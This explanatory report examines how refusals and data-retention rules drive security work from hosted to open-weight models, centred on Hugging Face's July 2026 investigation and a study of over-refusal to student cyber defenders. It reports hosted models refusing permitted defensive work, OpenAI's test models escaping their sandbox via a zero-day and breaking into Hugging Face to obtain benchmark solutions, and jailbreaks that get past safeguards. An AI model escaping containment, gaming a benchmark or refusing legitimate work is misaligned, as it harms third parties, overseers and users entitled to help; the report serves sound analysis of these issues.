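# How refusals and data residency concerns push sensitive work to less-guarded AI models

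## Why users leave hosted models and what they give up

Most people who use an AI language model use one that runs on its developer's servers. The developer decides what the model will help with, can store what users type, and can close their accounts. This doesn't interfere with most work, but people doing legitimate, sensitive work, such as analysing malware or summarising patient records, may find that the model refuses the task or that a law or contract requires them to keep their data on their own premises. Many of them turn to models they can download and run themselves.

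Displacement occurs when a restriction on one model leads a user to take a task to another. This complicates the case for restricting models, because a refused task may move to a less-guarded model, one with weaker refusals, no provider monitoring, or both. The refusal may then prevent less harm than it seems to.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet through a chat window or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Because every request goes through those servers, the provider can filter, log or refuse it. The best-known hosted models include Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT, from OpenAI.

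Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall traces much of the disagreement over such models to control. A company with a proprietary model can restrict how people use it and adjust the safeguards as new risks appear, while anyone who downloads a model can modify it and remove its safeguards. People often loosely call these models "open source", but their developers seldom release the training data or code. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, including the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families.

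An organisation can run an open-weight model on hardware it owns, on private hardware it rents in someone else's data centre, or through a company that hosts open models and charges by use. Owning the hardware gives the most control but takes the most money and skill. Renting avoids the purchase, and the organisation still decides what software runs and what that software records. Owning and renting are both forms of self-hosting, which means running a model on hardware that the user owns or controls. Hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks provide and maintain the hardware, and customers send them prompts much as they would to OpenAI.

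Businesses seem to like using open-weight models hosted by another company. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that they will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting. Together AI, which hosts such models, says its API traffic grew in nine months from about 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens (the word fragments models read and write) a month. So a company that has switched to an open model may still be sending its data to an outside provider, only a different one.

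### The layers of restriction on a hosted model

A guardrail is any measure that stops a model from helping with some requests. Hosted models have several, one on top of another.

The innermost safeguard is training, in which developers teach a model to decline certain requests. The resulting behaviour is stored in the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company trained Sol, its flagship model of summer 2026, to refuse prohibited help with cyberattacks even when users disguise their intent. Such training need not cause many mistaken refusals. In the biology tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of benign prompts, up from 91.7% for its predecessor.

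Filters, usually separate AI systems called classifiers, check what goes into the model and what comes out. Sol has two sets. The first monitors patterns in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, as it writes. If the patterns suggest harmful content, the answer pauses while a further check determines whether to block it. The second set scans every conversation. A fast classifier picks out biology and cybersecurity content, then a slower reasoning model sorts the flagged answers by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, though with some friction for benign users.

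OpenAI's policy allows security education, debugging and human-led searches for flaws in code. Its filters target large-scale automated vulnerability research and the chaining of exploits, and they apply only to users OpenAI has not vetted. News reports have sometimes made these limits sound like a ban. For example, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes Sol as having protections designed to block cyber work, which is too broad.

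Over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request, is partly a design choice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so a harmless question about a log file full of attack code can set them off.

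Hosted models can rely on both training and separate filters to refuse requests, so one can be weak without users noticing. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The group's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with its biology filters switched off, which rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request on training alone. A downloaded model comes with its training but not the host's filters.

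Some hosted services offer an answer from a weaker model when they flag a request. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a question on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes the many people who never ask about security or virology, and Anthropic's help page warns of high fallback rates for cybersecurity work. For software that uses Fable through the API, a flagged request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex choose to retry the prompt on a less capable model. Either way, the user stays on a monitored service, which probably keeps some people from leaving, provided the weaker model is good enough for the job.

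As the last layer of safeguards, OpenAI reviews accounts that cross set risk thresholds and can add monitoring, tighten the blocking, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the user. Repeated attempts at exploit chaining can count against an account, even though penetration testers, whom clients pay to break into their systems, make such attempts as part of their job. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is imprecise in cybersecurity, where attack and defence look so alike.

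By late 2026 both companies had replaced these models but kept the layers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still sends flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology queries now go to the newer Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and 5.5 also send some requests to Opus 4.8, including exploit generation and penetration testing, but they will scan source code for vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next-best model when Fable 5 came out, but it no longer is, so security specialists whose requests are flagged are now further behind other users than they were in June.

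OpenAI has increased some refusals and reduced others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick a model into cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. The standard version will not write proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Such code demonstrates that a flaw is real, and defenders use it to decide what to fix first. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. These results are compatible if ordinary users meet fewer refusals and security specialists meet more. Both companies run verified-access programmes for specialists, which relax refusals for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

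### Pushes and pulls

Refusals are the most visible thing about hosted models that drives users away. Many cyber defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after American hosted models refused. This is a hard problem for providers because attackers in recent breaches got help from models by posing as defenders, AsiaOne reports.

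Confidentiality concerns also push users away from hosted models, even when the model would answer their questions. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' clouds, to catch attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log every time a person viewed it, but a customer whose contracts forbid any outside copy cannot accept 30-day retention. Eligible customers can now use Fable 5.2 under zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers. Anthropic also plans a system that runs the safety checks on records in the customer's own infrastructure. Data residency rules require data to be stored and processed in a given country or on given premises. Fable 5.2 offers US-only processing at a 10% surcharge, which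 can satisfy a rule that data stay in the United States but not a rule that it stay in the user's building.

Users may also fear losing access to a hosted model, whereas nobody can recall one they have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

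The pulls are attractions of open-weight models that would draw users even if hosted models refused nothing. The most obvious is price. Constellation Research cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway routes customers' requests to many different models. In June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens on the gateway and less than 4% of the spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending. On average, a token from Anthropic cost at least thirteen times as much as one from an open-weight model. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because customers may well have sent Anthropic the harder work, and the figures cover only one gateway. The price gap matters most for agents, AI systems that may make dozens of model calls to finish one task.

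Customisation also draws users to open-weight models, which they can train further on private data. Fireworks reports that more than 95% of its traffic goes to models that customers have specialised in this way. The strongest models are hosted, which usually gives users a reason to stay. But users whose requests keep triggering a filter can't get answers from the strongest model, so their alternative to an open-weight model is Opus 4.8 or no answer.

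Users often leave for several of these reasons at once, because the same material can both trigger refusals and be confidential. The records of a break-in contain attack code, which sets off filters, and may also contain passwords and customer details that the victim does not want to share. A security team that analyses them on its own server may be avoiding refusals, protecting data and saving money, but may give a journalist only one of these reasons. The move counts as displacement by refusals only if the team would have stayed had the model agreed to help. Rising use of open-weight models does not establish this, because a fall in price would also increase their use.

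### What a user loses by moving

How much protection drops away depends on where the user goes.

| Where the model runs | Who receives the prompts | Trained refusals | Outside filters and account checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own servers | The laboratory | Fixed by the laboratory | Yes |
| A company that hosts open models | The hosting company | Those of the chosen model | Only if the hosting company adds them |
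| Rented private hardware | The user, on another company's machines | Those of the chosen model, which the user can remove | Only what the user adds |
| The user's own hardware | The user | Those of the chosen model, which the user can remove | Only what the user adds |

A hospital that runs an ordinary open-weight model on its own server loses the provider's monitoring but keeps whatever refusals the developer trained into the model. An uncensored model is an open-weight model whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed. A person who runs one at home loses both the refusals and the monitoring. If a hosting company runs it instead, there might still be a log that a person could check.

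OpenAI looks across conversations to try to distinguish persistent malicious behaviour from legitimate security work that uses the same technical terms, which no single refusal can do. It has also added monitoring to Astra to watch for and stop unauthorised actions by the model. A company that runs its own agent has to replace that protection by limiting what the agent can access and confining it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the system around the model and less on the model alone.

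Despite these losses, users gain confidentiality, which debates about misuse tend to leave out. A self-hosted model sends no patient record or unpatched flaw to an outside company, so that company has no copy to leak. For a careful user with lawful work, the move can lower the total risk, since the refusals were not protecting the public from that user.

Malicious users also benefit from leaving hosted models, because nobody monitors their use any more. The cases therefore first have to show who is leaving. Many attackers may not need to leave. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. These are prompts that defeat the safeguards across a whole class of requests. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, and the institute expected to find more.

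One episode suggests that a refusal can hinder defenders without hindering attackers, who can move to another model. The June export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic then found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. But Anthropic had strong reason to want that result, and the flaws were routine. The same may not hold for the hardest attacks, where the best hosted models are still ahead.

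## Hugging Face's investigation of an AI-driven break-in, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company's security team asked leading hosted models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work. The team finished the investigation with an open-weight model running on the company's own machines. Within days, critics of guardrails were citing the episode. It is good evidence that refusals can push a legitimate user to another model, but weaker evidence for most of the other claims people have used it to support.

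### The break-in and its source

Hugging Face stores datasets that outsiders upload, and its servers process them automatically. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had done this, but it did not know which model the system used. It suggested a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

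On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals of cyber tasks and switched off the filters it applies to customers. It had also confined the models to a sandbox whose only way out was a service for installing software packages. The models found a flaw in that service that its maker did not yet know about (a zero-day) and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

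OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and told Hugging Face the next day that the two were probably connected. An outside investigation later found that many agents took part in the attack, roughly 700 according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

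The attackers were a laboratory's own models with most of their guardrails off, and only the defenders had to change models. The case is therefore limited as evidence about displacement, because no malicious user switched from a guarded model to a less-guarded one.

### What the investigators had to read

After a break-in, a company needs to know what the intruder did, what it took and whether it can get back in. Hugging Face had an unusually full record because its team retrieved some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion. The logs came from a machine at another company that the agents had taken over and used as a base. The team matched them against Hugging Face's own logs and published the result as a technical timeline. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the timeline to 27 July, although much of the coverage began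 on the 28th.

The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the team grouped into some 6,280 clusters, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The pace was uneven, with 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the actions failed, and the few that worked were scattered among them. The company calls reconstructing so many actions by hand impractical, in passages that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

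iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the agents also left thousands of lines of hallucinated text in the logs, and that they repeated steps which had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies lost track of one another. They had scattered harmless benchmark code around the network that looked very like rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in a system. Even with AI analysis, responders could not always tell the two apart, and when they couldn't, they rebuilt the machine. They ended up rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure.

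Hugging Face wanted AI models to put the events in this record in order, list every credential the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It also wanted them to pull out indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as file names and network addresses, that show where an intruder has been.

All of these jobs require showing the model the attack itself. The logs contained working attack commands, the code that the exploits delivered, instructions sent between the agents and the machines they had taken over, and references to stolen credentials. A defender who wants to know what a piece of disguised attack code does has to ask a model to undo the disguise and explain the code. An attacker who wants to reuse someone else's exploit might ask for the same thing. The text of the request doesn't reveal who is asking, so a provider that knows nothing else about the customer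 has little basis for telling the two apart.

### The refusals and the switch

The team first used hosted models through commercial APIs. In its disclosure, Hugging Face said only that the providers' guardrails had blocked its requests. The technical timeline named the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reports. That phrase is vague, but it implies that the models did some of the work. Coverage of the incident often says that they simply refused, which is a slight overstatement.

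Commentators have also generalised about whose models refused. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, blames "leading Western AI models" in its post-mortem of the incident, but Hugging Face is only known to have named Anthropic's. Models from OpenAI or Google might have responded differently to the logs.

The timing probably made refusals more likely, because Fable 5 had gone back on sale less than two weeks before with stronger cybersecurity safeguards. The Stack mentioned the refusals alongside the wide safety margin that Anthropic had built into its classifiers. If those classifiers blocked the logs, they worked as Anthropic intended. But Hugging Face's disclosure does not distinguish blocks by a filter from refusals by the model itself, and the two have different remedies. A provider can fairly easily loosen a filter for one customer, but a trained refusal is part of the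 model. Opus refused, so Fable's fallback to an older Opus model might not have helped.

The team turned to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released in mid-June. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), Hugging Face ran a quantised version prepared by Nvidia. Quantising a model stores its weights as less precise numbers, so it needs less memory.

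The agents had cut the stolen data into chunks, scrambled the chunks and compressed them, so that a plain search of the logs would miss any passwords. They scrambled the data with XOR, an operation that combines data with a key and that anyone with the key can reverse, but they left the key scattered through the logs. With GLM-5.2, the team worked out the scheme, recovered the key and unscrambled the data. ZenML reports that this turned up roughly four times as many secrets as the team had first found. GLM-5.2 also helped build tools for browsing the 17,600 actions.

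A stolen credential stays dangerous until its owner revokes it. Finding four times as many may have improved safety less than it sounds, because Hugging Face replaced credentials very widely as a precaution, including on servers that the agents had not directly accessed. GLM-5.2 was good enough for what the team needed that week, but this doesn't show that it did the job as well as Fable would have with its safeguards relaxed.

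Hugging Face said a second benefit of working in-house was that no attacker data, and none of the credentials it referenced, left the company's environment. That can only be true of the work done on GLM-5.2, because a provider receives a request before blocking it. Whatever the team put into its first attempts had already left the environment, and anything sent to Fable fell under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Hugging Face did not disclose whether those attempts included live credentials.

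The order of events also helps show why Hugging Face switched models, which is usually hard to establish in such cases. It tried the hosted models first, so it was evidently willing to send them at least some of the material, and it switched when they would not do the work. The case is therefore a fairly clear example of refusals pushing work to another model, with confidentiality as an added benefit.

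### How much time the refusals cost

*The safety penalty*, an essay by Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, contends that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but doesn't say by how much. Hugging Face says AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. Both claims can be true, because Hugging Face is comparing AI analysis with analysis by hand, while Talos is comparing the actual response with one in which the first model had not refused.

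*Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a report on a panel held by the security training organisation SANS Institute, gives the only other timing figure. Rebuilding timelines across Hugging Face's systems took about a day, compared with three or four without AI. This figure also doesn't show how long the refusals delayed the work. That would require the time between the first blocked request and the first useful answer from GLM-5.2, which neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor the panel gives.

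The last action in the timeline was on the afternoon of 13 July, and by 16 July Hugging Face was describing what GLM-5.2 had found in more than 17,000 events. If the team started on the full log after the attack ended, the failed attempts, the switch and the first round of analysis together took about three days at most. The switch itself may have taken only hours.

Another delay is better documented and had nothing to do with guardrails. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring system detected and linked signs of the intrusion, but it underestimated their severity and did not alert the staff on call. ZenML notes that this slowed the response. The agents took more than 11,500 actions over the weekend, going by noze's daily counts. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

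In Hugging Face's account, people contained the attack by shutting down the vulnerable component and cutting off internal network access, while GLM-5.2 analysed the logs. AsiaOne's headline nevertheless credited the Chinese model with a role in "stopping" the rogue agent. As far as the published accounts show, the refusals did not leave the intruder free to carry on. A delay in the analysis would still have mattered, because the company would have spent longer knowing that credentials were missing but not which ones.

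Other victims might lose much more time. Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models, and it has the hardware and staff to start one up during a crisis. Cisco Talos concedes that most organisations lack both. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without a big server could analyse such an attack with a much smaller model, and another replied that four small machines could run GLM-5.2 itself.

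A company with no fallback model has to work by hand. Rob T. Lee, then chief of research at SANS, who co-wrote the post-mortem, told the panel that this is still possible and compared it to riding an ordinary bicycle after an electric one. By the panel's figures, the company would lose two or three days, though it could well lose more with 17,600 noisy actions to read.

### Whether GLM-5.2 was "unconstrained"

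Many accounts describe GLM-5.2 as a model without limits. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used it to analyse malware "without safety restrictions". Cisco Talos calls the model "unconstrained" but later in the same essay says, more defensibly, that it has far fewer restrictions than Western hosted models.

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, which avoided a provider's filters and account reviews but not any refusals Z.ai had trained into the model. Quantising a model isn't meant to remove those. One reader of the disclosure wondered whether the team had altered the model or its standing instructions to prevent refusals. The disclosure mentions no such change and doesn't say whether GLM-5.2 ever refused a request.

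The model was less guarded in that nobody outside Hugging Face monitored or filtered it, and its trained refusals were weak or narrow enough to allow this work. But there is no good reason to call it uncensored. Its refusals may have been sensibly narrow, since a model could agree to explain a past attack, which was all the company needed, and still refuse to plan a new one.

### The reactions and the interests behind them

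Hugging Face had a commercial reason to tell this story because its business rests on open models. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million that summer, according to The Stack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had already opposed US policies that would restrict open models on safety grounds. Machine Heart's *Hugging Face Funds 6‑Hour Free Compute for GLM‑5.2* reports that the company had also paid for people to try GLM-5.2, the model in this story, when it came out.

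People with no such interest support some of the story. OpenAI, which has little to gain from promoting a Chinese competitor, confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies made contact. OpenAI's statement doesn't confirm the refusals. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem does describe them, but it draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's team, so it isn't fully independent. Lee offers better support, having met similar refusals in separate tests, even with models well below the most capable. The account is also plausible because Anthropic had said that its filters would catch legitimate security work.

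David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, soon wrote on X that American companies had no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security," he added (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Sacks also cited a report that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) traced the report to a single developer's claim.

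Sacks was right that the guardrails got in the way of a defender, but this case is not enough to establish the broader conclusion. That conclusion assumes that a refusal achieves nothing if any available model will do the task. Whether that is true depends on how many people switch and how well the other model performs. Hugging Face could switch because working with AI models is its business, but a less skilled attacker who met the same refusal might have given up.

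Delangue told Forlini that attackers already use agents and respect no guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. A team in the middle of an incident cannot have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or its account flagged for asking. A responder who keeps resubmitting attack code could lose access for other work as well.

Both men spoke before OpenAI's admission. Delangue said the team had probably caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved, but there were no humans behind it. The attacking models also hadn't ignored the guardrails that OpenAI's customers face, because OpenAI had switched those off. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, a conclusion it has an obvious interest in reaching. If that is correct, the break-in happened partly because guardrails were missing, so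 it is a poor argument for having fewer of them.

After the admission, Delangue still wrote, in a post quoted by AsiaOne, that all defenders, not just a chosen few, need more powerful models without restrictions. Hugging Face had been more careful in its own disclosure. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," the company wrote, adding that it was passing its experience on to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed it. Defenders can follow that advice and still want hosted models to refuse strangers who send them exploits.

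Security specialists were similarly divided. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told AsiaOne that defenders are at a disadvantage when safety rules restrict them while attackers can still get capable models. *When guardrails go wrong*, published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, also blamed "excessive guardrails". Mari DeGrazia, who teaches a SANS course on using local models in forensics, was more moderate. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* recommends keeping a local model for such work but not relying on local models alone, since hosted ones are usually the best available.

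Others thought the refusals were the wrong focus. Schneier, a veteran writer on computer security, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer crime law, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. On the SANS Institute's panel, Ciaran Martin, who directs a SANS network for security leaders, called the incident a failure of testing and containment and warned against building strategy on circumstances that should rarely recur. His warning partly applies to the forensic lesson too, since few companies will ever have to read the logs of several hundred escaped research agents. But ordinary break-ins also leave behind attack code and stolen passwords, and a filter would handle those no better.

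The providers said little about the refusals in public. Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to AsiaOne. In response to the break-in itself, Anthropic says it carried out a large review of its own cybersecurity tests, which found unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. OpenAI, asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, pointed to its statement of 21 July, which announced that Hugging Face was joining its trusted-access programme for vetted defenders. The announcement came five days after Hugging Face had published its first findings from GLM-5.2. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, favoured the general approach of trusted access and urged the laboratories to control who gets which capabilities instead of removing the guardrails.

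## An experiment on how often models refuse legitimate defenders

Hugging Face's security team met refusals during one unusual break-in, but a single case can't show how often other defenders meet them. Scale AI, which sells training data and model testing to AI developers, tried to measure this with real prompts. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) counted how often three models refused students defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of 2,390 prompts. Refusals were much more common for some kinds of work than for others, but a few of the most striking percentages are based on very few prompts.

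### The competition and the count

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live systems while professional security testers attack them. The organisers authorise all of this, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake. That is mostly fair, though some prompts would worry a provider that knew nothing about the sender. To train contestants for a try-out, one student asked for a tool that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds, and an attacker could use the same tool.

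The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt seems to have gone to only one model, so the differences between models may partly reflect differences in what the students asked.

The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I can't help" and "against my guidelines". They meant to catch flat refusals, softer refusals with an explanation, and generic advice that avoided useful detail, and they combined all three into one figure. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post on Scale AI's website, instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and adds that counting vague answers would raise the figure.

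A phrase search can wrongly count a response as a refusal or as help. The list included "I'm unable to", which a model might write because it has no access to the student's server, and "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. Vague advice with none of the listed phrases would count as help.

Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand to check the search. The search had flagged half of these answers as refusals, while the researchers counted only 35%, so Campbell and colleagues call their published rates upper bounds. But only 12.2% of all the answers were flagged, so flagged answers must have been overrepresented in the sample. The search and the researchers agreed on 80% of the sample, which implies about 35 false alarms among the 100 flagged answers and 5 missed refusals among the other 100. Unflagged answers are seven times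 as common as flagged ones in the full data, so even a low miss rate means many missed refusals. If the researchers drew evenly from both groups, the false alarms and misses roughly cancel, and the true overall rate is still about 12%. The rates for particular kinds of work are less certain, because the errors may not cancel within each one.

### What the models refused

| Prompts | Share refused |
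|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

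Claude refused about three times as often as Llama. A student who switched from Claude to Llama would probably have been refused less often, but still sometimes.

The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening is odd. Hardening means tightening a computer's settings so that an intruder has less to exploit, and it involves less talk of attacks than malware analysis does. Some of the responses counted as refusals may have stated that the model couldn't change settings on a machine it had no access to. The number of prompts may also have been small. Campbell and colleagues don't give counts for each kind of work in their text, and 7 refusals out of 16 prompts would produce the same rate.

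The researchers searched the students' prompts for 11 attack words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models were 2.7 times as likely to refuse a prompt with one of these words as a prompt with none. However, the published percentages imply that only about 118 prompts contained one, and that models refused about 36 of them. Models also refused about 255 prompts with none of the words, which is nearly nine in ten of all refusals.

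The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict refusals, and the results support the same conclusion. Each classifier's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the presence of attack words or claims of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests for their general resemblance to harmful ones, so a defender who avoids the word "exploit" may gain little.

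### Whether stating authorisation backfires

Students who wrote that they were on the blue team (the defending side) or had authorisation were refused more often than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learnt to distrust such claims because attackers often make them in jailbreaks. But students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request sounded bad, in which case the request itself would have caused the refusal. The word list was also too broad, since it included "defender", which would match a question about Microsoft's antivirus program of that name.

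The researchers tried to separate the effect of claiming authorisation from that of the request itself by rewording prompts to remove the claim and keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but they describe rewording prompts that models had refused, and a model may answer on a second try what it refused on the first. If they retried only those prompts, the rate could fall but not rise. The paper doesn't describe resubmitting the same prompts unchanged, which would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance. Fewer than 150 prompts stated any authorisation, so the fall amounts to around ten refusals.

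The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, but by the same arithmetic there were only about ten of them. Campbell also reports that models were somewhat more willing to help with an attack already under way, but not when the prompt contained attack words or a claim of authorisation.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused a request to search a company's cloud storage for credentials, download them and erase the logs, but carried out the same request when it had a different introduction. They conclude that a model should judge the technical content of a request, because anyone can claim to have a good reason. Campbell and colleagues want models to take more account of intent and authorisation.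 These positions are compatible if the provider checks authorisation outside the conversation, because the model then doesn't have to rely on the user's claim.

### What the study leaves out

Campbell and colleagues write that they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result, so their study gives no evidence on whether refusals lowered scores. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because stronger teams may ask for more advanced help and so be refused more often.

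The study also didn't measure what the students did after a refusal. They may have reworded the prompt, tried another model or done the job by hand. The study therefore measures over-refusal, a possible cause of displacement, but not how often displacement happens. Campbell argues that attackers face no equivalent constraint, but the study included no attackers, so it can't show whether the same refusals would have stopped them.

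### Refusals in a ten-step task

Campbell and colleagues worry more about refusals to agents than to people, because a person can reword a refused request, while an agent may fail silently partway through a job. Suppose an agent must have ten requests answered to finish a task, and each has an independent 12.2% chance of being refused. The chance that none is refused is 0.878^10, or about 27%, so about 73% of tasks would meet at least one refusal. That share would be about half at Llama's refusal rate of 6.6% and 89% at Claude's 19.5%.

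Real refusals are correlated, because the steps of a task tend to concern the same material. An agent that can't get a model to explain one piece of malware will probably have trouble with the next piece too. If refusals were perfectly correlated within each task, models would refuse every step of only 12.2% of tasks and no step of the others. The average would still be 1.22 refusals per task.

The competition data help to estimate where the true figure might lie between 12% and 73%. For each prompt, the researchers looked at the ten others closest to it in meaning. Among the neighbours of a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the neighbours of an answered one. If the steps of a task are about as alike as these neighbours, about 47% of ten-step tasks would meet at least one refusal under a standard model of clustered outcomes (the beta-binomial). This is only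 a rough guide, since the students' prompts were single questions.

In tests of actual agents, safety interruptions cluster strongly on certain tasks. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports on 12 combinations of model and agent software, each of which worked through 89 general computing tasks many times. Safety measures at OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted 98 runs, all on the same 16 tasks. Random interruptions would have affected about 60 tasks. One security task triggered both companies' filters under every test condition. An average refusal rate is therefore a poor guide for a team that handles malware all day, and that team has the strongest reason to look for another model.

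Whether a refusal makes a task fail depends partly on the software around the model. OpenAI's coding tool automatically retried interrupted requests, and 25 of its 43 affected runs finished, 23 of them successfully. All 55 refusals from Anthropic's models ended the run. Fable 5's fallback to the older Opus 4.8 often kept work going, and Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of Fable's requests in these tests. But Opus 4.8 also refused on one protein-design task.

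### Whether newer models refuse more

The experiment tested the students' prompts on models from 2024, and no one seems to have published a test of the same prompts on current models. Newer studies used different and often riskier requests. Together, they suggest that over-refusal has risen since 2024 for work that involves exploits, although Anthropic has eased its filters since June 2026. They don't show whether it has risen for everyday defensive questions.

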